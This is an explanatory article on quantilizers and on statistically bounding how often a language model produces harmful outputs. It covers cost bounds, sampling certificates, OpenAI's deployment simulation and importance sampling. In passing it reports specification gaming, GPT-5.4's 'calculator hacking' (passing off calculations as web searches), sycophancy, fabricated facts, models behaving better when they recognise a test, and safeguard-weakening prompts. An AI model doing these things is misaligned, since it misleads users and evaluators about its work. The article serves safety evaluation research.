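# Estimating how often a language model produces harmful outputs, to justify its use as a quantilizer's base distribution

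## What is a quantilizer, and what does it need from its base distribution?

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted probability distribution over options, called the base distribution, instead of taking the single highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in the 2015 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. She proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most a known multiple of the base distribution's. A language model is an obvious candidate for the base distribution, but the proof is then useful only if the model seldom produces harmful outputs.

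### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model computes a score for every token, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response ends. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed vocabulary of tokens with continuous vectors, and so loses the explicit probability distribution.

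The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same factorization in its proofs. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Almost any particular long response is this improbable, so assessing safety requires summing over many responses. The query risk of a prompt is the total probability of all the harmful responses to it. The harm rate is the average query risk over a stated distribution of prompts. Both depend on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that labels an output harmful or harmless.

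Temperature divides the model's token scores before the softmax. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at temperature 1. These become roughly 99%, 1% and 0.01% at temperature 0.5, and 70%, 22% and 7% at temperature 2, so the rarest token is about 600 times as likely at temperature 2 as at 0.5. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, which leaves a quantilizer only one output to choose. A harm rate therefore applies to a model at a particular temperature.

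Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. This pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, in any manner found in its training data. Developers then usually fine-tune it, mostly so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) summarizes one common procedure, in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust the language model to increase its reward while keeping it close to its starting point. Either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model could serve as a base distribution, but validating them poses different problems.

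### The problem with maximizing

Taylor started from the premise that a utility function, the rule that scores outputs, rarely covers everything its author cares about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system that has the task of making money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes one of the milder cases seen in practice, an agent in a boat-racing game that maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race.

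*Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) describes the same failure statistically. It treats the utility function as an estimate of an output's true value and assumes that the estimate is accurate on average over the base distribution. The estimate can still be very wrong for an output with a tiny base probability, because that output barely affects the average. If the estimate is much too high, a search for the highest-scoring output will tend to select that output.

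### The definition and the cost bound

Let B(y) be the base distribution's probability of output y, and let q be a fraction above 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer ranks the outputs by utility and keeps those at the top whose base probabilities add up to q. It discards the rest and multiplies the kept probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to one. If the cutoff falls partway through an output's probability, the quantilizer keeps only the part above the cutoff. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the base distribution itself, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer over the outputs that the base can produce.

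The bound takes two steps. An output's new probability, Q(y), is either B(y)/q, some part of that, or zero. Hence, for every output,

Q(y) ≤ B(y)/q.

Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) preserves the inequality, and adding up over all outputs gives

Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(y)c(y).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If the cost is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the others, the quantilizer's probability of harm on a prompt is at most the query risk divided by q. Averaged over prompts, this probability is at most the harm rate divided by q.

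Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best rule under a limit of this kind. If another rule made some output more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, it would break the limit when all the cost fell on that output. So a rule that meets the limit for every possible cost can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. Quantilization gains the most utility under that cap by making the top-scoring outputs as likely as the cap allows.

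Suppose there are ten possible outputs, and output 1 has the highest score but is harmful, which the utility function's designer failed to foresee. The last column shows best-of-N selection, a related procedure discussed below.

| Output | Utility | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (harmful) | 100 | 1% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 80 | 4% | 20% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 70 | 10% | 50% | 33.0% |
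| 4 | 60 | 15% | 25% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 50 | 20% | 0 | 13.7% |
| 6 | 40 | 15% | 0 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 30 | 15% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 10% | 0 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 10 | 6% | 0 | below 0.01% |
| 10 | 0 | 4% | 0 | below 0.01% |

The first three outputs account for 15 of the 20 percentage points, so output 4 contributes only 5 of its 15 points, which become 25% after the multiplication. Average utility rises from 43.3 under the base to 71. A maximizer would score 100 and cause harm every time, while the quantilizer causes harm 5% of the time, which equals the limit of 1% divided by 0.2. If output 4 were the harmful one, the limit would be 75% and the actual rate 25%. If it were output 10, the limit would be 20% and the actual rate zero. The limit holds in each case, without anyone needing to know which output is harmful. But lowering q to 0.01 would leave only output 1 to sample from and make harm certain,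 so q has to stay well above the harm rate.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation requires that the cost is never negative, and its result is useful only if someone knows that the base distribution's expected cost is small. It doesn't require knowing which outputs are harmful or assuming that the utility function is any good.

Carey worked out what happens when the first condition fails. He splits the true value of an output into the explicit utility and a hidden remainder, and assumes the remainder averages at least −k over the base distribution. If the remainder never exceeds a constant c, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected utility minus k/q minus (1/q − 1)c, and no other rule has a better guarantee. If the remainder has a lower bound but no upper bound, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the explicit utility has the better guarantee. If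 it has neither bound, only imitation has any guarantee.

This is because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in an average. If half of a base distribution's outputs did great unnoticed good and the other half did equally great unnoticed damage, the distribution would look harmless on average. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could keep the damaging half and drop the rest. A harm rate avoids this problem because it counts harmful outputs without subtracting the good done by others. But it counts all harms equally, so a claim about expected damage also requires a limit on how bad a single harmful output can be.

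The bound also covers only one selection at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Two successive selections at q = 0.125 can make a particular pair of outputs 64 times as likely as under the base, since each selection can multiply the probability by 8. With a language model, the selection should therefore apply to whole responses, because selecting the better half of the options at each of 200 tokens could make a particular response 2²⁰⁰ times as likely.

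Carey's experiments with quantilizers had mixed results. He built three simulated games with deliberately misleading scores. Agents that learned to maximize those scores gamed them in all three, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. Compared with simple imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only one of the three for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution to which the bound applies. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, considers how to train a quantilizer well an open problem.

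### A language model as the base

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that a person could sample from many times without getting a bad output, but nobody knows how to write one down. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests learning one instead, by training a model on human-written text and prompting it with a description of a good person about to carry out the task. The outputs should resemble what such a person would do. Jermyn notes that the model may imitate someone who merely thinks of himself as good, and that as q falls, the quantilizer selects outputs from less likely authors, possibly including a deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

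A short forum note by Carey gives a reason to doubt that such a model is safe just because human writing is ordinarily harmless. He argues that a model such as GPT-3 is already a kind of quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt of probability p can make what follows up to 1/p times as likely as it was in human text overall, and that factor is astronomical for a prompt of even a few dozen tokens. Any assurance therefore has to come from measuring the model's behaviour on the prompts it will actually receive.

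The *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a close relative, best-of-N selection, is widely used. A program draws N responses from a model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of returning an output when no two outputs tie. It is Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the base probability of a score no higher than the output's and G is that of a strictly lower score. The difference F − G is the output's base probability, and because neither F nor G exceeds 1, Fᴺ − Gᴺ is at most N(F − G). Best-of-N therefore has the same cap on each output's probability as a quantilizer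 with q = 1/N. As the table shows, best-of-N gives lower-scoring outputs gradually less probability, whereas the quantilizer excludes those below a cutoff. Best-of-N also gains slightly less utility, about 67 against the quantilizer's 71.

A cap on how much more likely each output can become is stronger than the restraint in ordinary fine-tuning, which usually limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so rare outputs have little effect on it. Raising a class of harmful responses from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a ten-million-fold increase, takes a divergence of only about 0.15. Choosing the best of ten samples can't make any response more than ten times as likely, even though the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues prove for its divergence is higher, at about 1.4.

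A quantilizer built this way takes more computation because it draws about 1/q samples for each answer. Jermyn points out that the gain, measured in bits of selection, is only the logarithm of that number, so a thousand samples give about ten bits. He doubts that this can compete with using a larger model.

### The limited-bits objection

The same arithmetic supports a more basic objection, that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a tight limit on its output. In a fixed, long pseudo-random list of samples from the base distribution, at least one of the first few multiples of 1/q entries will almost certainly be in the top fraction q, and specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer limited to that many bits of output can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random programs or random actions, any strategy that can be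 described in n bits has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ will match the best of these strategies. Researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output as a safety measure and found it unsatisfying, so by this argument quantilizers are unsatisfying too.

The equivalence is sound, but its second half depends on a base distribution of random strategies. In that distribution, a harmful strategy with a short description has a probability close to q, so the cost bound permits harm with near certainty, as in the example with q = 0.01. In a model of careful human work, the length of a plan's description does not determine its probability. If one response in a billion is harmful, the best of a thousand is harmful at most once in a million times, however the ten bits of selection are used. A commenter on Jermyn's post likewise expects the filtering to matter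 much less than the danger that the training distribution was never safe.

An operator who tolerates a probability t of harm thus needs evidence that the base model's harm rate is at most q × t, which can easily be too small for ordinary sampling to establish. The evidence must apply to the model, temperature and kind of prompts that the quantilizer will use.

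## How low must the harm rate be, and can ordinary sampling show it?

Under the cost bound, an operator who will tolerate a probability ε of harm per response needs a base harm rate of at most qε. With q = 0.01 and a tolerance of one harmful response in a million, the base rate must be at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. A tolerance of one in a million still allows a service that returns a million responses a day to produce one harmful response a day on average.

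The requirement becomes much stricter if a system quantilizes each of T steps separately, as an agent might with each action in a task. The factors of 1/q multiply to 1/qᵀ, so the base must produce harmful sequences at a rate of at most qᵀε. With q = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the rate can be at most 10⁻¹⁰ for two steps and 10⁻¹⁶ for five. To keep the overall factor at 100 across five steps, the operator would have to raise q to about 0.4.

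The guarantee is better if the query risk is at most r after every history the system could reach. Each step then adds at most r/q to the probability of harm, and T steps add at most Tr/q. But sampling from the base measures the average query risk over histories the base tends to produce, and a quantilizer's earlier selections can lead it into histories the base almost never reaches.

### Harms of different severity

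Suppose a base model causes a harm of cost 1 with probability 10⁻⁴ and a harm of cost one million with probability 10⁻⁹. The common harm adds 10⁻⁴ to the expected cost of a response and the rare one adds 10⁻³, ten times as much, although the rare one accounts for only about one in 100,000 harmful responses. An evaluator who looked only at the total harm rate would barely notice the rare harm.

An operator can instead set a separate limit for each level of severity. If harms of cost C may add at most d to the quantilizer's expected cost, the base distribution must produce them at a rate of at most qd/C. With C = 10⁶, d = 10⁻³ and q = 0.01, the limit is 10⁻¹¹.

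Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also argue that a safety measure should relate severity to probability. They score the severity of each response and estimate the probability that the score reaches a chosen threshold. If the score is always a whole number, adding these probabilities over every threshold from 1 upwards gives the expected severity. Severity is easy to score in their experiments, which concern wasteful behaviour such as very long or repetitive responses, but dangerous advice has no such obvious scale.

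### Why a limit on divergence would need a far safer base

The requirement would be much harder to meet if the only restraint on the new policy were its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base. Let p be the base's harm rate, h the new policy's probability of harm, and K the divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Merging all harmful responses into one outcome and all harmless ones into another can't increase the divergence, so

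h ln(h/p) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left side is equal to h ln(1/p) + (1 − h) ln(1/(1 − p)), minus the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability h. That entropy is at most ln 2, and the term with 1 − p is never negative. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

h ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

With p = 10⁻⁸ and K = 10, the limit on the probability of harm is 10.69/18.42, or 0.58. A policy can reach it, because moving 58% of the probability onto the base's harmful responses, in their original proportions, gives a divergence of almost exactly 10 nats. A quantilizer's divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), so a quantilizer with the same 10-nat limit has a q of about 1 in 22,000 and a probability of harm of at most 0.022%.

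A safer base helps little here, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the base rate p. Lowering p from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ only halves the limit, to 29%. With K = 10, lowering the limit to one in a million would require a base rate with more than four million zeros after the decimal point. A particular fine-tuned policy may produce harmful outputs far less often than its limit allows, but the divergence alone can't establish that.

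*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives this inequality and several variants. One variant, h ≤ p + √(K/ln(1/p)) for small p, is tighter when the divergence is tiny. At K = 0 the policy is identical to the base, and the variant correctly gives p as the bound on the probability of harm, while the simpler formula gives 3.8%. At K = 10 the variant gives 74%, and the simpler formula is tighter.

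### What a clean sample shows

The direct way to measure a harm rate is to draw n prompts independently from the prompt distribution, sample one response to each, and count the responses the judge labels harmful. Clopper–Pearson intervals convert this count into bounds on the true rate. They use exact binomial probabilities, so they remain valid when the count is small or zero. For a count of x, the 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which x or fewer harmful responses would have a 5% probability.

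When none of n sampled outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound p on the harm rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n. A safety argument that only needs the upper bound can use 3/n.

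Ten thousand clean samples therefore show only that the harm rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could still cause harm 3% of the time. The table gives the number of clean samples an operator needs for different choices of q and ε.

| q | Tolerated harm, ε | Required harm rate | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
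| 0.1 | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

Someone also has to judge all of these responses. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 300 million responses would need about 95 years without a break, so the judge would almost certainly have to be another model.

These sample sizes also assume that none of the sampled responses is harmful. If the true harm rate were 10⁻⁸, 300 million samples would contain three harmful responses on average and would have only a 5% chance of containing none. At 10⁻⁹ that chance rises to 74%, so a model has to be about ten times safer than required to have a good chance of passing. A single harmful response raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would have needed 474 million samples to reach the same conclusion. The evaluator must also choose n in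 advance. Anyone who keeps sampling until the bound looks acceptable, or repeats the test until a run contains no harmful responses, no longer has 95% confidence.

The samples must also be independent. Drawing 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts gives a million responses, but it doesn't justify a bound of 3 in a million on the harm rate. If one prompt in 10,000 always led to a harmful response, the evaluator would have a 37% chance of missing every such prompt, however many responses were drawn per prompt.

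An operator could instead test the quantilizer itself. Showing that it causes harm at most once in a million responses takes three million harmless responses, each selected from about 1/q = 100 base samples. That again comes to 300 million base samples, although the judge needs to label only the three million selected responses. But the result would apply only to the utility function in use, and the reason to validate the base is that a bound on its harm rate covers every utility function.

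### Finding harmful outputs gives a lower bound

The cost bound requires an upper bound on the harm rate. Finding harmful responses and adding up their probabilities gives only a lower bound, because the search may have missed some.

Nazeri and colleagues show how far apart the two can be for a single prompt. Their method searches the tree of possible responses token by token, prioritizing branches that are likely and whose activations resemble those of known harmful responses. Whenever the judge labels a branch harmful, the program adds that branch's exact probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true query risk, even if the similarity measure predicts harm poorly.

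In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a simple word list served as the judge. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, direct sampling found no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the harm rate, consistent with about 70 responses. The tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ with the same budget. A related request to Microsoft's Phi-4 gave an upper bound of 26% or more and a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A larger budget would have lowered the upper bounds only in proportion to the number of samples.

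A lower bound can still rule a model out. If an operator required a query risk of at most 10⁻⁸ on every prompt, the Llama model would fail on this prompt by a factor of about 40. A low result can't show that a model passes, because the search may have been weak.

A quantilizer can amplify the probability of any harmful responses that an evaluator misses. Suppose the evaluator finds and blocks harmful responses with a total probability of 10⁻⁶ but misses others totaling 10⁻⁷. The evaluator has caught ten elevenths of the harmful probability, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce the remaining harmful responses at a rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the tolerated level of one in a million. Eshra and colleagues make the related point that automated red-teaming finds severe failures by concentrating on prompts that cause them, so it no longer measures how probable those failures are under the original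 prompt distribution.

### Statistical certificates

Several research groups already use Clopper–Pearson intervals to certify language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such certificates. A Lumos program defines its prompt distribution explicitly, by sampling parts of a graph and inserting them into a template. The graph might link related questions, so that a path through it becomes a conversation. The program sends each prompt to the model, passes the response to a judge, and computes an interval from the results. The samples meet the independence condition because each prompt is a fresh draw from the same procedure.

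The certificates that Chaudhary and colleagues report are far too coarse for a quantilizer. They tested models that answer questions about driving scenes, with 200 samples per test. In one scene, Qwen2-VL correctly answered that a right turn was possible 83% of the time in clear weather, but only 6% of the time in heavy rain (95% interval 3% to 10%). Two hundred samples are plenty to detect a model that fails 90% of the time, but even a perfect score would have left an upper bound of 1.8% on the failure rate. Calls to the model took up 99% of the running time, so most of the extra time needed for a tighter interval would go to generating more responses.

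In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues compared sampling with Beaver, a program that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that a model breaks a rule in response to a given prompt. The rule prohibited revealing a private email address, and the prompts included instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards. Averaged over ten tests of 50 prompts each, Beaver's limits on the probability that Qwen-3 would reveal an address were 24% and 48%. The interval based on one sampled response per prompt was 1% to 6%. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that their samples reflect only the model's default way of choosing tokens, while Beaver considers all possible generations. A sampling certificate therefore holds only for the settings used in the test.

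### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest direct measurements come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often a new model would misbehave by replaying users' real conversations with its predecessor. They sampled user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after removing identifying information, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team applied the same judge to real traffic to check the forecasts.

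The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the upper limit on a quantilizer's rate of the same misbehaviour if GPT-5.4 were its base distribution and q were 0.01.

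| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Measured after release | Limit for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 32% |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 11% |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 6.3% |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.5% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.6% |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.4% |

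Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a web search. Even the rate for self-harm is 3,700 times the required 10⁻⁸. These behaviours are common enough to count by sampling, which shows that the model would fail the requirement by a wide margin.

The forecasts were fairly accurate by ordinary standards. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so 7 times. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, but it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories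 that changed substantially.

For a quantilizer, though, underestimating the harm rate is much worse than overestimating it, and the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 8 of the 11 categories that concern disallowed content and sensitive conversations. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Sampling error can't explain this. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it rested on three or four cases, and a 95% upper bound would have been below 5 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that if the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A Clopper–Pearson bound allows only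 for sampling error, so a validator would have to add a margin for differences between the environments.

Models may behave better when they recognize a test, and replaying real conversations also reduces this source of error. When asked to classify its own conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, but at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. Outsiders without access to OpenAI's traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of its conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

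OpenAI acknowledges that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none. To avoid estimates of zero, Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count, so a sample of 200,000 with no cases gives an estimate of 1 in 400,000. A safety argument would have to use the 95% upper bound from the same sample, which is six times higher, at 3 in 200,000.

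Their limit for detecting unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour was higher still. They assumed that an automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit could rule out new kinds only at rates of at least 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 35,000. It found no new kinds in GPT-5.4.

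The required rate of 10⁻⁸ is 500 times lower than 1 in 200,000, and showing it would take 300 million clean samples, about 230 times the number of conversations in the study. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is ten times the allowed rate, but it would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For failures this rare, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the cases where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias.

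## Can importance sampling measure rare harmful responses?

Importance sampling is the standard way to make such a correction. An evaluator draws responses from an altered model (the proposal model) that often produces harmful ones, then weights each response to undo the effect of the alteration. The weighted responses are used to estimate the query risk of the original model (the target) on one prompt.

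### The estimator

Let B(y) be the target's probability of response y and P(y) the proposal's. Let H(y) be 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 otherwise, so that the query risk r is the sum of B(y)H(y) over all responses. The evaluator draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the proposal and computes

r̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ)H(yᵢ), where w(y) = B(y)/P(y).

The average value of each term is

Σ P(y) × [B(y)/P(y)] × H(y) = Σ B(y)H(y) = r,

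because P(y) cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true query risk. The only condition is that the proposal gives some probability to every harmful response the target can produce.

Suppose the target answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, and a proposal produces the same harmful answers, in the same proportions, 10% of the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. A thousand samples from the proposal would contain about 100 harmful answers, giving an estimate of about 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 10⁻⁴. A thousand samples from the target would probably contain none.

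How much the estimate varies from run to run depends on the proposal. Its variance is

(1/n) × [Σ B(y)²H(y)/P(y) − r²].

This is zero when P(y) = B(y)H(y)/r, which is the target's own distribution restricted to harmful responses. Every draw from this ideal proposal is harmful and has a weight of r, so one draw would be enough to find r. But calculating the proposal's probabilities requires already knowing r, and nobody has a practical way to sample from it.

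A real proposal can fall short of the ideal by producing too few harmful responses or by producing them in the wrong proportions. If a is the share of its responses that are harmful, the variance divided by r² is

[(1 + d)/a − 1]/n,

where d is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the target and the proposal produce the various harmful responses in the same proportions. With a = 0.1 and d = 0, 900 draws give a standard error of 10% of r, however small r is. Direct sampling needs about a million draws for the same precision when r is 10⁻⁴, and ten billion when r is 10⁻⁸. A proposal that is harmful all the time can still perform terribly if d is large.

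### How many draws are enough

A sample size based on the variance can be larger than necessary, because a few responses with huge weights may dominate the variance even when most estimates are good. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) instead work out how many draws bring the estimate close to the truth with high probability. For a rare event, this number is roughly eᴰ, where D is the average of ln(w(y)/r) over harmful responses drawn from the target. D is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one.

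The formula correctly gives 1/r draws for direct sampling, where every weight is 1, and gives one draw for the ideal proposal, where D is zero. Long responses are harder to match closely because small differences at each token add up. If a proposal differs from the ideal by an average of 0.05 nats per token, D is 10 nats for a 200-token response, and the evaluator needs about 22,000 draws.

The formula is only approximate when the weights of harmful responses differ widely. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an exact condition. The estimate converges to the true value if and only if n becomes much larger than w(y)/r for nearly all the harmful responses that the target would produce. A good average is not enough if the proposal undersamples a substantial part of them.

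### Harmful answers that appear only after many samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five fine-tuned models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first measured how much a single response per prompt can miss. They drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing refusals. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table compares the results with those from a single response per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token.

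| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one top-token response | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling could also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

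Some of the increase may come from the change in temperature, and some from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Still, a single refusal is poor evidence about a base distribution. A request with one harmful answer in 10,000 has an estimated query risk of 10⁻⁴, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise to 1%.

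### Building the proposal model

The proposal starts as a copy of the target. While the copy generates text, a program shifts its activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. Angell and colleagues find this direction by comparing average activations on contrasting sets of examples. The copy needs no retraining. Because it has the same vocabulary as the target, the program can compute any response's exact probability under both models, and therefore its weight. The method needs access to the target's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial models.

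A strength setting controls the size of the shift. A stronger shift makes harmful responses more common but less like the target's, so it can increase the estimate's variance. Angell and colleagues add two settings that keep the proposal closer to the target.

One of them mixes the two models at every token. The next token's probability is α times its probability under the target plus (1 − α) times its probability under the shifted model, where α is the mixing share. As long as α is above zero, the proposal can produce any response the target can, which is required for an unbiased estimate.

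The other setting is t, the number of tokens the proposal draws from the altered model before switching back to the unaltered target. After the switch, the proposal and the target assign the same probabilities to each token, so these cancel in the weight's ratio and only the first t tokens affect the weight. This should work well when the opening of a response largely determines whether the rest is harmful.

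Angell and colleagues choose all three settings by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest D. Writing out the divergence gives

D = constant − (1/r) × Σ B(y)H(y) ln P(y),

so the best settings are those that give the target's harmful responses the highest average log-probability. That average is itself hard to sample directly, so the program estimates it by importance sampling too. It draws exploratory responses with randomly chosen settings, weights the harmful ones by their probability under the target, and scores every combination of settings on a grid. Scoring a combination only requires computing the probabilities of responses that the program already has.

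The team did this with 10% of the requests and then used the selected combination for all of them. A harmful response that never appeared in the exploratory draws did not influence the choice.

### The efficiency results

With the settings fixed, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal and compared their estimates with the frequencies in 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to those frequencies. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate a query risk near 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

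For every target model, the optimized proposal had lower error than the other proposals tested, which used different shift strengths.

They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), which arise without a harmful request, using 20 leading questions for each. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each response was coherent and showed the behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

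Importance sampling probably reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples, because computing each weight requires evaluating both models. But a method that needs a tenth as many responses also needs a tenth as many calls to the judge, which could matter a great deal if each call takes a lot of computation.

### What the comparisons leave unchecked

The reference values are uncertain. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 × 10⁻³ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. With one harmful response, the interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end. Agreement with a reference this uncertain is weak evidence that an estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

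Angell and colleagues also excluded every request with no harmful response among the 10,000. According to the counts in the table, this removed 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Importance sampling is most needed for these requests, which are also the most relevant to a quantilizer. For the comparison, the researchers also raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value, so a severe underestimate would have looked milder than it was.

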